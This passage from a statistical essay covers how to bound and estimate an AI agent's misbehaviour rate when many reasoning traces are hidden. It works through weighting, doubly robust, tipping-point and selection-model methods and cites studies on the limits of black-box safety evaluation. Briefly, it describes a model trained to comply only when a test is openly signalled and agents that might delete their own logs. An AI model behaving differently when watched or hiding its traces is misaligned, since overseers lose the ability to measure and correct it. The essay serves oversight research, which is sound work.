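Ranges matter most when someone has to make a decision. Suppose the company will keep its agent in service only if fewer than 2% of runs misbehave. The same visible traces are consistent with a rate of 0.4%, if no hidden run misbehaved, and a rate of 6.4%, if one hidden run in ten did, so they can't establish whether the agent should stay in service.

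In *Post-Audit Mirage*, Behera and Payal (2026) prove a lower bound on the probability of error for any decision rule in this position. They consider a safe world and a harmful world, where any record produced before an agent update goes live is as likely in one world as in the other. Based on the record, the rule deploys the update, holds it back or abstains. It may also use random numbers, provided they work the same way in both worlds. If the rule abstains with probability r, it makes the wrong decision with probability at least (1 − r)/2 in at least one of the worlds.

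1. The rule receives the same input in both worlds, so it deploys with the same probability d in both, holds back with the same probability b, and abstains with the same probability r.
2. Deploying is the error in the harmful world, where it happens with probability d. Holding back is the error in the safe world, where it happens with probability b.
3. The three probabilities add up to 1, so d + b = 1 − r. Two numbers with that sum cannot both be less than half of it, so the larger is at least (1 − r)/2.

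A rule that abstains 20% of the time is therefore wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the worlds. A deterministic rule that never abstains is always wrong in one of them. Only a rule that always abstains avoids all error.

Behera and Payal present this as a standard statistical argument applied to agent audits. It concerns the worse of the two worlds and does not estimate how likely that world is. A company with good reason to think the harmful world is very unlikely may be right to deploy, but that reason has to come from outside the record.

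Two worlds often produce slightly different records. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) covers this case using the total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probability in one world and its probability in the other. If both worlds are equally likely, even the best rule that always picks one of them is wrong with probability (1 − distance)/2. Srivastava applies this to a model that behaves safely except on rare trigger inputs. If a trigger turns up in one test in 10,000, then 1,000 random tests will probably all miss it, and the best rule is still wrong at least 45% of the time. Running 100,000 tests would almost certainly expose the model, because the bad behaviour is visible when it occurs. If it occurs only in hidden reasoning and never shows in the actions, the distance is zero however many runs the company collects.

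*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reaches a similar result for models that can tell when they are being tested. Good behaviour in a test shows only that the model belongs to a class of models that look alike under that test. As an existence proof, Santos-Grueiro trained the small open model Llama-3.2-3B to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation, but its behaviour diverged when the signal was only implicit. Tests can still find violations and measure compliance under the tested conditions.

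### When fresh outcomes separated the worlds

Behera and Payal also built 272 matched pairs of simulated agent updates, each with a safe and a harmful version that have the same public record over 50 rounds. The agent changes who may access a route in 100 pairs, replaces a schedule in 100, and changes how a shared server handles requests in 72. In one illustration, a hospital gives on-call clinicians a temporary token for exporting records. The tokens expire before the next shift in the safe version, but a separate program keeps renewing some of them in the harmful one. The audit before deployment looks the same in both because it does not include the settings of either system.

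All 13,600 public records matched byte for byte, and nine decision rules made the same choices in both versions of every pair. The identical choices were almost guaranteed because the rules received identical inputs and the same random draws. The result confirms that no hint of the answer leaked into the records, but it doesn't show how often such pairs occur in real deployments.

Behera and Payal then gave a monitor new information about whether harm occurred in individual cases after the update. The monitor estimates a range for each affected group's harm rate. It approves the update if every group's range is at or below 15%, rejects it if any group's range is entirely above 15%, and otherwise returns "cannot determine". After 2,500 attempted observations, it had approved 62.5% of the safe updates and rejected 63.2% of the harmful ones. By 5,000, it had classified all 272 pairs correctly,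 and it approved no harmful update at any stage.

Harder conditions produced much worse results. Behera and Payal varied how far the harm rate was from the threshold (2.5, 5 or 10 percentage points), how common the affected group was (2%, 10% or 50% of cases) and whether the monitor received all the outcomes or half of them. Only 4 of the 18 combinations met their standard for reliable separation within 20,000 attempted observations. After 20,000 attempts, the monitor had still not reached a decision in about 70% of simulated sequences. When the group makes up 2% of cases and half the outcomes are missing, 20,000 attempts yield only about 200 useful observations.

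Some of the delay came from the monitor's wide margins, which it needs because it allows for someone checking its results after every observation. With two groups and 1,000 outcomes from one of them, its formula gives a margin of about 9.5 percentage points either way. A different method that also allows constant checking succeeded in 9 of the 18 combinations. An ordinary interval succeeded in 12, but it is valid only if the overseer fixes the sample size in advance.

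The monitor also relies on the missing outcomes being unrelated to harm, and it cannot detect when they are related. New outcomes from the experiment can distinguish the two worlds if the harm eventually shows outside the trace, for example as a leaked record or a broken service. But if the overseer can recognise the misbehaviour only by reading the reasoning, new runs with the same gaps will not distinguish them. The overseer then needs to read some of the hidden traces, ideally a random sample.

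### The objection that the ranges are too wide

Statisticians have long complained that worst-case bounds are too wide to use. Manski recounts that William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, but that by 1977 Cochran considered the resulting figures too large to be useful. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes the same complaint about bounds on the effect of a treatment, which often cannot establish whether the treatment helps or harms. People would presumably make the same complaint about a safety team's estimate of "between 0.4% and 60.4%".

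The width of the worst-case range is useful because it shows how much a narrower answer depends on assumptions. The company's visible-only estimate of 1% amounts to 100 misbehaving runs. The company observed 40 of these and extrapolated the other 60 to traces that nobody read. Stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". People who disagree about the hidden runs can still agree on the worst-case range, and then argue about the specific assumption that would narrow it.

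A wide range can also settle some questions. If a developer says its agent misbehaves in fewer than 0.1% of runs, the 0.4% floor disproves that claim for these 10,000 runs. In the COVID-19 study, the range for infections was about 50 percentage points wide, but its floor still showed that Italy's fatality rate among infected people was at most 8.6%, well below the 12.5% among confirmed cases.

It is much easier to prove from visible traces that a misbehavior rate is too high than that it is acceptably low. If 1% of the readable runs misbehave, the company would have to read about 99% of its traces to prove without assumptions that fewer than 2% of all runs do. An overseer who can read less than that and still reports a low rate is relying on an assumption or on other evidence, and should say which.

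Manski also argues that a decision-maker does not have to pick one value from the range. One option is the minimax-regret rule, which means choosing the action whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Suppose each run brings in $1 and each misbehaving run costs $20, so the agent is worth keeping if fewer than 5% of runs misbehave. If the range is 1% to 1.6%, the company should keep the agent. If the range is 1% to 60.4%, wrongly withdrawing it costs at most 80 cents a run, while wrongly keeping it could cost about $11, so the company should withdraw it under this rule. The rule's weakness is that an extreme value can decide the outcome even if nobody finds it plausible.

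A better criticism is that the range leaves out things the company knows. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) points out that two data sets can have the same bounds even though only one contains clear evidence of an effect in some subgroup, and recommends reporting both the bounds and the subgroup evidence. In the company's log, most of the 40 known cases were in the few readable long runs. If they had been spread evenly, the worst-case range would have been the same, but the company would have had much less reason to worry about the 4,600 long runs it could not read.

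## Correcting for visibility that depends on recorded features

In the log of 10,000 runs, the visible-only estimate of 1% mostly reflects short runs, because most long runs are hidden. The company can correct the estimate using run length, which it knows even for hidden runs. The correction works if traces are missing at random given length, meaning that misbehavior is equally common in hidden and visible runs of the same length.

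### Stratification and weighting

Stratification takes the misbehaviour rate for each kind of run and averages these rates according to how common each kind is in the whole log. With R, Y and X as before:

P(Y = 1) = Σₓ P(Y = 1 | R = 1, X = x) × P(X = x)

Without the condition R = 1, this formula is the law of total probability. The missing-at-random assumption allows the company to add the condition, because the rate among visible runs of one kind then equals the rate among all runs of that kind. For this log, the corrected estimate is 0.0025 × 0.5 + 0.0775 × 0.5 = 0.04, or 4.0%, which is four times the visible-only estimate.

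He, Wang and Li (2025) prove in *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* that the same formula can recover the result of an experiment whose participants are unrepresentative. In one of their examples, a drug trial recruits 70% of severely ill patients and 30% of mildly ill ones. Researchers can correct for this by averaging the two groups' results in their true proportions, if they know those proportions and if recruitment was unrelated to the outcome among equally ill patients.

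Inverse-probability weighting gets to 4.0% by a different route. Each visible run stands for itself and for the hidden runs like it. If π(x) is the chance that a run with features x is visible, each visible run gets the weight 1/π(x), and the estimate for n runs is:

rate = (1/n) × Σᵢ Rᵢ × Yᵢ / π(Xᵢ)

Each of the 9 short cases counts for 5,000/3,600 runs, for a total of 12.5. Each of the 31 long cases counts for 5,000/400 runs, for a total of 387.5. Together they make 400 misbehaving runs in 10,000, or 4.0% again. *Assessing quality of life in a randomized clinical trial* describes the weighted sample as a "pseudo-population" with no missing data. Here it has 5,000 short runs and 5,000 long ones, like the log.

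The two methods always agree when the company can sort its runs into a few groups and take the shares from the log. With many features, most groups have too few visible runs, and the company needs a statistical model. It can model misbehaviour and fill in the hidden outcomes, or it can model visibility and weight the visible outcomes. Seaman, White and colleagues (2012) note in *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* that filling in outcomes is generally more efficient but more complex, and that a poor model of either kind can cause serious bias when much of the data is missing. A company monitoring agents can probably model visibility better than misbehaviour, because it can look up many of the settings and faults that hide traces, while misbehaviour is rare and much harder to predict.

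Weighting can also change the estimate of how much a monitor gains from reading traces. Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *ICYM2I*, simulated 10,000 cases with two yes/no sources of information and an outcome that was "yes" only if both sources were. The two sources were equally useful, but the second was missing in 80% of cases where the first was "yes" and in 20% of the others. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a model that used only the second source scored 0.93 on the complete cases, and a model that used only the first scored 0.66. Weighting changed the scores to 0.85 and 0.83, close to the true values of 0.84 and 0.83. When the outcome was "yes" if either source was, the partly missing source instead looked less useful than it was. A company that measures the benefit of reasoning traces only on runs that have them could therefore overestimate or underestimate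 it.

### The conflict with the 1.6% ceiling

The corrected estimate of 4.0% conflicts with the upper limit of 1.6% from the previous section. That limit follows from assuming that at least half of hidden misbehaviour shows in actions, given that actions proved misbehaviour in 60 hidden runs. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95% interval around 4.0% runs from about 2.7% to 5.3%. At least one of the assumptions behind the two figures is therefore probably false.

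If the traces are missing at random given length, about 360 hidden runs misbehaved, and their actions proved it in only 60 of them, or one in six. If half or more of hidden misbehaviour shows in actions, at most 120 hidden runs misbehaved, so hidden runs misbehaved far less often than visible runs of the same length.

The visible runs can help decide between these. Suppose actions alone would have proved misbehaviour in 20 of the 31 visible long cases, which is 5% of the 400 visible long runs. Even if all 60 proven hidden cases were long runs, they would be only 1.3% of the 4,600 hidden long runs. Hidden and visible long runs would clearly differ, and the company would have to give up the assumption that length explains visibility. If actions would instead have proved only 5 of the 31, the visible share would be 1.25%, which fits the hidden runs well, and the "at least half" assumption would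 look wrong.

The company can do this check because it can see the actions in every run. The check does not cover misbehaviour that never shows in actions, which could still be more common or less common in hidden runs than in visible ones.

### Two chances to get the model right

A doubly robust estimate uses a prediction of misbehaviour and a model of visibility together. If m(x) is the predicted misbehaviour rate for runs with features x, the estimate is:

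rate = (1/n) × Σᵢ [ m(Xᵢ) + Rᵢ × (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) / π(Xᵢ) ]

The company predicts an outcome for every run, measures the prediction errors on the visible runs, and uses the weights to estimate the errors across the whole log. With a large sample, the resulting estimate will be close to the true value if either the prediction model or the visibility model is correct.

We can check this by hand on the company's log. Suppose the company wrongly predicts a 1% misbehaviour rate for every run but uses the correct weights. The predictions add up to 100 cases. The visible short runs contained 9 cases against a predicted 36, and the difference of −27 becomes −37.5 after weighting. The visible long runs contained 31 cases against a predicted 4, and the difference of 27 becomes 337.5. Adding the weighted differences to the predicted total gives 100 − 37.5 + 337.5 = 400 cases, or 4.0% of runs.

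Zeng, Arbour and colleagues simulated the same four combinations of right and wrong models in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025). They drew 10,000 observations with a true average of 5 and made a model wrong by leaving out a curve in the data. The last three columns of this table give their average squared errors. In the column for the company's log, the wrong prediction is 1% and the wrong visibility is 40% for every run.

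| Models used | Company's log, doubly robust | Zeng and colleagues: prediction only | Weighting only | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 4.0% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Only the prediction right | 4.0% | 0.06 | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Only the visibility model right | 4.0% | 2.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Both wrong | 1.0% | 2.06 | 2.69 | 2.58 |

In practice both models are usually a little wrong. The bias of the doubly robust estimate then depends on the product of the two errors, so it can be much smaller than the bias from using either model alone. Suppose the company predicts 6% for long runs when the truth is 7.75%, and estimates their visibility at 10% when it is 8%. Weighting alone gives 6.2%, but the doubly robust estimate is 7.4%.

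A doubly robust estimate offers less protection than its name suggests, because both of its models use the same recorded features and both fail if those features do not explain visibility. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) makes the general point that no estimate of the average among non-respondents is strongly robust if it uses only the observed data.

### Correcting a cheap score with fully read runs

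The prediction in a doubly robust estimate can come from anywhere, including an action-only monitor that scores every run. In prediction-powered inference, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, an analyst combines many such cheap scores with a small set of true labels:

rate = average score on all runs + average of (true label − score) on the fully read runs

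The method gives valid intervals no matter how good the scores are, but better scores give narrower intervals. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) splits the variance into a part from the scores, which shrinks as more runs are scored, and a part from the monitor's errors, which shrinks as more runs are labelled.

Suppose a company uses a monitor to score 10,000 runs and fully reads another 1,000 picked at random, of which 40 misbehaved. From the labels alone, the estimate is 4.0%, give or take 1.2 percentage points. An accurate monitor flags 4.5% of all runs, and on the labelled runs it misses 3 cases and raises 8 false alarms. The corrected estimate is 4.5% − 0.5% = 4.0%, with a margin of about 0.8 points. A worse monitor that flags 6%, misses 10 cases and raises 30 false alarms also gives 4.0%, but the margin is 1.3 points, slightly wider than without the monitor.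 *PPI++* (2023) fixes this problem by adapting to the quality of the scores.

But plain prediction-powered inference needs a random sample, and readable traces usually are not one. Suppose an action-only monitor flags 0.5% of short runs and 4% of long runs in the original log, or 2.25% overall. Among the 4,000 visible runs, it flags 34, while a full reading finds 40 cases. The plain formula adds the difference, 6/4,000 or 0.15 points, to the monitor's overall rate and gives 2.4%. This correction is too small because the monitor flags too many short runs and too few long ones, and visible runs are mostly short. Applying the earlier weights raises the correction to 1.75 points and returns the estimate to 4.0%. The weighted version is the doubly robust formula with the monitor's score as the prediction. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes the same combination for evaluations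 in which a language model rates every item and people review some of them.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, estimated average ratings of chatbot conversations when the rated conversations differed from the ones of interest and some raters had dropped out. One of their three datasets was fully synthetic. The other two started from real conversations, but one of those used a language model in place of human raters. A 95% interval should contain the true average 95% of the time. Intervals from PPI++, which does not adjust for these problems, did so 3%, 0% and 1% of the time on the three datasets, while those from the best doubly robust method did so 100%, 93% and 86% of the time. The PPI++ intervals were also narrow, so an analyst could not have detected the error from the output.

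### Extreme weights

Each visible long run in the company's log counts for 12.5 runs, which is acceptable because 400 are visible. If only 10 of the 5,000 long runs were visible, each would count for 500. The overall estimate would then be about 0.1% if none of those 10 showed misbehaviour and 5.1% if one did. The formula would still be unbiased, but an estimate that depends so heavily on one trace is too unreliable to act on.

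The problem gets worse when the analyst estimates visibility from something as complicated as text. In tests by Guerdan and colleagues, weighting alone missed the true average by about 25 points on a 100-point scale on one of the two datasets with real conversations. They got better results by learning the weight directly instead of estimating its numerator and denominator separately. This raised the coverage of doubly robust intervals from 32% to 86% on the other real dataset. Zeng and colleagues suggest instead choosing weights that make the visible group match the whole on its recorded features. Analysts also often cap large weights, but a cap makes the visible long runs stand for too few hidden ones, which brings back some of the original bias.

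### Runs that are not independent

The interval from 2.7% to 5.3% assumes that the runs are independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that one user task can include several of an agent's action sequences or random seeds. If the 400 visible long runs were ten attempts at each of 40 tasks, and attempts at the same task nearly always ended the same way, the company would have about 40 independent observations. The margin around 4.0% would then grow from 1.3 percentage points to about 4.

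Zeng and colleagues studied this problem together with missing labels, using 81,937 messages from 9,808 conversation trees. People had rated messages for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. Since the researchers had all the ratings, they could hide some and check each method against the true average. They made the chance of hiding a rating depend on the message's content and on whether a person or the assistant wrote it.

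For all four ratings, intervals based only on the remaining labels missed the true average, and the doubly robust estimates were closer. The interval for humour still missed the true average when Zeng and colleagues treated messages as independent, but contained it when they allowed for related messages within a tree. In a second version, the chance of a missing rating depended on the conversation so far. Adjustment improved the estimates for quality, humour and toxicity, but not clearly for creativity. Allowing for related messages widened the intervals by at least 10%.

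Their separate simulation of the second version is relevant to agents, because a provider may be more likely to drop a reasoning summary late in a long conversation with many tool calls, as happened with o3. Models of missingness that used a summary of the history had smaller errors than those that used only the current step. An overseer should therefore record what happened earlier in the run as well as the features of the call with the missing trace.

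The study is good evidence that the correction works when its assumptions hold. Zeng and colleagues hid the ratings themselves, using a rule that depended only on recorded features, so the ratings were missing at random by design. A company with real hidden traces has no guarantee that their visibility depends only on recorded features.

### Runs that are never visible

Both methods need at least some visible runs of every kind, a condition statisticians call positivity. If the company could not read any long runs, stratification would have no rate for them and weighting would require dividing by zero. The company would know only that short runs contribute 0.125 percentage points and long runs contribute between 0 and 50, so the overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 50.1%.

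Extrapolating from the visible kinds of run can give an estimate outside even a wide valid range. In an example from *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, an agent's true success rate is 52.5%, and 20% of its runs are of a kind that nobody has labelled. The valid range is 44.5% to 64.5%, but applying the results from short runs to all runs gives 43.1%.

If every request with the display switched off has an empty trace, positivity fails because no visible run has the display off. The company therefore cannot use the setting as a feature, and has to argue that it is unrelated to misbehaviour after accounting for other features such as the application and the date. The Claude Code rollout has a similar problem with dates. Weighting by date could correct for the gaps in the week when readable and hidden blocks overlapped, but not for those in the weeks after it.

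### Carrying rates over from open-weight models

A closed model whose provider never releases raw traces is the most important case of zero visibility. Suppose the company has complete traces for 5,000 runs of an open-weight model and none for 5,000 runs of a closed one. It could group the open-weight runs by length and task, and apply their misbehaviour rates to the closed model's runs. This is valid only if:

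P(Y = 1 | X, closed model) = P(Y = 1 | X, open-weight model)

Guerdan and colleagues call this kind of assumption "no concept drift" and say that the recorded features have to be rich enough to describe the outcome in both populations. Here that means runs with the same length, task and tools would have to be equally likely to involve misbehaviour, whichever model did the work. But developers train models differently so that they will behave differently.

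*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark of whether models act on what they know about their own weaknesses, provides data for a rough test. One of its measures is the confident failure rate, which is how often a model goes ahead on its own in a subject it is weak in and gets the answer wrong. This is a failure of judgment rather than rule-breaking, but the question is still whether one model's rate predicts another's. Wang tested 16 models, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro was proprietary.

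The 15 open-weight models failed in 39% to 100% of such cases. Predicting each model's rate from the average of the other 14 gives an average error of 13 percentage points, and an error of 39 points for DeepSeek-V3. The overall average for the 15 models was 64%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 94% of the time. Using a model from the same developer would not have been reliable either, because DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate of all the models and DeepSeek-V3 the highest. Part of the spread arises because different models are weak in different subjects, and a comparison that adjusted for subject and difficulty might be more accurate. Even so, these figures don't support applying a rate from other models to a closed model without checking.

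A monitor's accuracy may not carry over from one agent to another either. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* reports an earlier analysis of three automatic judges that decided whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. When the analysts corrected each agent's success rate using error rates measured on the other agents, the corrected rates ranged from 10 percentage points too high to 19 too low. Length itself may not be the cause, but the pattern shows why a catch rate measured on one agent's runs may be wrong for an agent that produces longer ones.

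A company that wants to apply misbehaviour rates from open-weight models to a closed model could first hide each open-weight model's traces in turn and predict its rate from the others. If those predictions fail, the company has no reason to trust them for a model whose traces it cannot read. It could also give the open-weight and closed models the same tasks and compare the misbehaviour that shows in their actions. A clear difference would rule out equal rates for that kind of misbehaviour, while a match would support the assumption of equal rates only for misbehaviour visible in actions. Neither test measures misbehaviour that appears only in the closed model's reasoning. Measuring that requires someone to read at least some of its raw traces, and even a modest sample from the provider or an outside assessor would be more informative than a large number of open-weight runs.

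Without such a sample, the transferred rate is a guess about the closed model. The company can still use the rate for planning, such as deciding which tasks to watch most closely, but should not report it as a measurement.

### Features nobody recorded

Everything so far assumes that the company recorded the features that matter. Suppose that half of the 5,000 long runs gave the agent administrator rights, and that the log does not include permissions. The 400 visible long runs might have divided like this:

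| Long runs | All | Visible | Misbehaving among the visible | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With administrator rights | 2,500 | 100 | 19 | 19% |
| Without | 2,500 | 300 | 12 | 4% |
| Total | 5,000 | 400 | 31 | 7.75% |

If visibility is random within these smaller groups, the true rate for long runs is the average of 19% and 4%, or 11.5%, and the overall rate is 5.9%. Correcting for length raised the estimate from 1% to 4%, which is closer but still too low. In other cases, correcting for one feature and not another can make an estimate worse. The company cannot discover the problem from its log, because the log has no column for permissions.

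Missing data can therefore bias an estimate even if weighting hardly changes it. In MIRROR's main experiment, for example, Wang compared models that decided for themselves whether to attempt a task with models under an external system that took over decisions in their weak subjects. Among answers that arrived, the average confident failure rate fell from 64.5% to 18.9%, and Wang gives the average reduction as 72.9%. But API failures had removed 28% of the task components. These failures did not occur completely at random, since they were related to features such as the model, the subject and the difficulty.

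After inverse-probability weighting, the reduction was still 72.9%. When Wang counted missing answers as wrong, it fell to 55.5%, with failure rates of 70.6% without the external system and 34.9% with it. The paper's main text gives slightly different figures of 73.5% and 55.9%. The weighted result means that the recorded features linked to API failures had little effect on the size of the reduction. The missing answers could still have been worse than those that arrived from the same model on similar tasks.

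The benefit of the external system remained under both treatments, which is reassuring. The worst case for the claimed reduction is that the missing answers would have been right when the models decided for themselves and wrong when the external system was in charge. Counting missing answers as wrong does not test this case, because it raises the failure rate in both conditions. The worst case is implausible, but weighting cannot rule it out, and Wang also reports a wider range for answers missing not at random.

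## Testing conclusions when hidden runs may be worse

The corrected estimate of 4.0% holds only if hidden runs misbehave as often as visible runs of the same length. If misbehaviour makes a trace more likely to be hidden, perhaps because a safety filter reacts to it or the agent deletes its own log, hidden runs misbehave more often than that and 4.0% is too low. Reweighting the visible runs cannot fix this, but the company can calculate how much more often hidden runs would have to misbehave to change its conclusion.

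Medical researchers have the same problem when patients drop out of a trial, possibly because the drug did not work for them. The US National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) recommends reporting, for every trial, how the findings depend on assumptions about the missing results.

### Pattern-mixture models and delta

A pattern-mixture model divides the runs by pattern, here visible and hidden, and gives each pattern its own misbehaviour rate. The analyst estimates the visible rate from the data and then chooses how the hidden rate relates to it. A simple choice is a ratio, delta, which is how many times more common misbehaviour is in hidden runs than in visible runs of the same kind. If p(x) is the misbehaviour rate among visible runs with features x, the overall rate is:

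P(Y = 1) = Σₓ P(X = x) × [P(R = 1 | X = x) × p(x) + P(R = 0 | X = x) × delta × p(x)]

When delta is 1, the traces are missing at random and the formula gives the stratified estimate. In the company's log, the 1,400 hidden short runs and 4,600 hidden long runs would then include about 360 misbehaving runs, at rates of 0.25% and 7.75% respectively. For any delta, the overall rate, including the 40 known cases, is (40 + 360 × delta)/10,000.

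| Delta | Misbehaving hidden runs | Overall rate | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4% | No hidden run misbehaved |
| 0.17 | 60 | 1.0% | The visible-only estimate is right |
| 0.44 | 160 | 2.0% | |
| 0.5 | 180 | 2.2% | Hidden runs are half as bad as visible ones |
| 1 | 360 | 4.0% | Traces are missing at random given length |
| 1.28 | 460 | 5.0% | |
| 2 | 720 | 7.6% | Hidden runs are twice as bad |
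| 2.58 | 929 | 9.7% | One hidden long run in five misbehaves |

The visible-only estimate of 1% is correct only if hidden runs misbehave a sixth as often as visible runs of the same length.

The tipping-point method works backwards from a decision. Suppose the company will keep the agent only if fewer than 2% of runs misbehave. The agent meets this standard only if delta is below 0.44, meaning hidden runs are less than half as bad as comparable visible ones, so the finding that it fails is fairly robust. With a 5% standard, the agent passes at delta 1 but fails once delta exceeds 1.28, so the decision would reverse if hidden runs were just over 28% worse than comparable visible ones.

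The tipping points are uncertain because the 7.75% rate comes from only 31 cases. Allowing for sampling error, the figure of 360 could be from about 240 to 480. The tipping point could then be between 0.33 and 0.67 for the 2% standard, and between 0.96 and 1.9 for the 5% standard.

The scale for delta also matters. A ratio of rates is easy to explain, but a delta of 13 would imply that more than 100% of hidden long runs misbehave. For yes/no outcomes, the National Research Council suggests the logarithm of an odds ratio, which keeps every rate between 0 and 1. Doubling the odds of misbehaviour gives an overall rate of 7.1%, close to the 7.6% from doubling the rate. Multiplying the odds by ten gives 21.7%, while multiplying the rate by ten gives 36.4%, so anyone reporting large deltas has to specify the scale.

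### Defending a range for delta

A range of 0.5 to 2 gives an overall rate between 2.2% and 7.6%. Whether that range is reasonable depends mainly on what hid the traces.

If a display setting hid the runs, delta differs from 1 only because of features that the log does not record. The earlier example of administrator rights suggests how large their effect can be. Long runs with those rights misbehaved almost five times as often as other long runs and were a third as likely to be visible, yet hidden long runs misbehaved only about 1.5 times as often as visible ones. For delta to exceed 2, an unrecorded feature would usually have to be even more strongly related to both misbehaviour and visibility, or several would have to act together.

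Delta can be much higher when a safety filter decides which traces are hidden. In the earlier redaction example, about half of the redacted runs misbehaved, against 1% of the readable ones, so delta was about 50. The limit of 2 would be far too low there, and it would be just as hard to defend if a developer had picked which traces to show.

A company whose traces went missing for different reasons should therefore use more than one delta. Suppose that 360 misbehaving hidden runs are expected at delta 1, 300 of them hidden by settings and 60 by a filter. If delta ranges from 0.5 to 2 for the first group and from 1 to 10 for the second, the overall misbehavior rate ranges from 2.5% to 12.4%. If delta is 1 for settings, the rate passes 5% once delta for the filter exceeds 2.7. A delta that high would not be surprising for a filter that reacts to dangerous content. *Estimating treatment effects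 in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes a similar two-way analysis in the evoke and evoke+ drug trials, where researchers varied their assumptions to find the combinations that would change the conclusion.

Evidence from actions can rule out some values of delta. Actions proved misbehaviour in 60 hidden runs, so delta is at least 0.17. The earlier assumption that at least half of hidden misbehaviour shows in actions is equivalent to assuming that delta is at most 0.33.

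### Who should set the range

In clinical trials, researchers commit to their sensitivity analysis before they see the results. The international guideline requires protocols and analysis plans to specify at least one in advance, according to a summary by ECRIN, a European clinical research network. The *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial*, a study of therapies for the language disorder aphasia, commits its researchers to calling the results equivocal if plausible values of delta could overturn them.

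By that rule, with a range of 0.5 to 2, the company can say that more than 2% of its runs misbehave, because the tipping point of 0.44 is outside the range. Its evidence on the 5% standard is inconclusive, because that tipping point, 1.28, is inside the range. If the company had chosen the range after calculating these numbers, it could have set the upper limit at 1.25 and reported that the agent passed the 5% standard.

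There is no general rule for how far from 1 a tipping point should be. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, a paper on patients' own reports of their health, advises against fixed numerical thresholds and compares the tipping point with the smallest difference that matters to patients. For agents, a tipping point of 1.28 might be reassuring if a server dropped traces by chance but alarming if a filter removed them.

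People may also fail to agree on a range. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* recommends the tipping point when researchers struggle to specify a range. The company could then report 0.44 and 1.28 and let readers judge. The National Research Council also mentions averaging the results over the possible values of delta, but considers this suitable only with reliable prior information about delta, which few overseers have.

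ICH (2020), the international guideline for drug trials, describes its framework partly as a way to strengthen dialogue between a trial's sponsor and the regulator. Agent monitoring needs a similar division of roles, because a company that wants to keep its agent benefits from a narrow range. The provider should disclose what its filters look for, and the company can describe its own settings and logs. But someone without a stake in the agent, such as an outside assessor, should approve the range before anyone calculates the estimate.

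### How far a moderate departure moved MIRROR's result

In Wang's MIRROR benchmark, the external system reduced confident failures by 72.9% among answers not lost to API failures. In a sensitivity analysis that assumed what Wang calls a moderate departure from missing at random (α = 0.5), the reduction could be anywhere from 12.3% to 77.8%.

Even the 55.5% figure, which counts missing answers as wrong and which Wang calls conservative, is 43 percentage points above the bottom of the new range. The external system helps at every value in the range, so under a moderate departure we can still conclude that it reduces failures, but not that it removes most of them. Readers may disagree about whether 0.5 is moderate, since that depends on how strongly API failures were related to whether the missing answers were right.

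### Selection models

A pattern-mixture model specifies how much worse the hidden runs are. A selection model specifies how much harder it is to see the misbehaving ones. The National Research Council notes that each version of one model corresponds to a version of the other, and for a yes/no outcome both can use the same odds ratio. Take the account in which one hidden long run in five misbehaves:

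- The odds of misbehaviour are 920 to 3,680 among hidden long runs and 31 to 369 among visible ones, a ratio of about 3.
- The odds of a hidden trace are 920 to 31 for misbehaving long runs and 3,680 to 369 for innocent ones, also a ratio of about 3.

The company can therefore answer whichever question it knows more about, though the analyst has to supply the number either way. Someone who understands how a filter works, for example, may find it easier to estimate how often it hides misbehaving runs than how bad the hidden runs are.

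James Heckman's selection model, which the economist published in 1979, tries to estimate the number from the data. It has two equations. The first determines whether a trace is visible:

visible if a₀ + a₁X + a₂Z + u > 0

The second determines the outcome. In the original model this is a quantity, for example a score from 0 to 100 for how severe the misbehaviour was:

severity = b₀ + b₁X + e

X stands for the recorded features, and Z is a factor that changes visibility but not behaviour. The terms u and e cover everything the log does not record. Heckman's method assumes that u and e are jointly normal with correlation r. If r is negative, the unrecorded factors that make a run unexpectedly severe also tend to hide its trace.

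Among visible runs, the average severity is then:

b₀ + b₁X + r × s × λ(c), where c = a₀ + a₁X + a₂Z and λ(c) = φ(c)/Φ(c)

Here s is the standard deviation of e, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at c, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of c. The ratio λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is the correction term. The analyst applies it in four steps:

1. Fit the first equation to all runs, which gives each run a value of c.
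2. Calculate λ for each visible run. It is 0.47 for a run that had a 72% chance of being visible, like the company's short runs, and 1.86 for one that had an 8% chance, like the long ones.
3. Regress severity on X and λ, using only the visible runs. The coefficient on λ estimates r × s.
4. Predict the severity of every run from b₀ + b₁X, without the correction term.

If the coefficient on λ is −5, visible long runs are on average 9.3 points less severe than all long runs, and visible short runs are 2.3 points less severe than all short runs.

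For a yes/no outcome, the second equation becomes "misbehaves if b₀ + b₁X + e > 0". Adding λ to an ordinary yes/no regression is no longer exactly right, so analysts fit both equations together. They choose the coefficients and the correlation that best fit the numbers of hidden runs, visible runs with misbehavior, and visible runs without misbehavior.

### Why the model needs an outside factor

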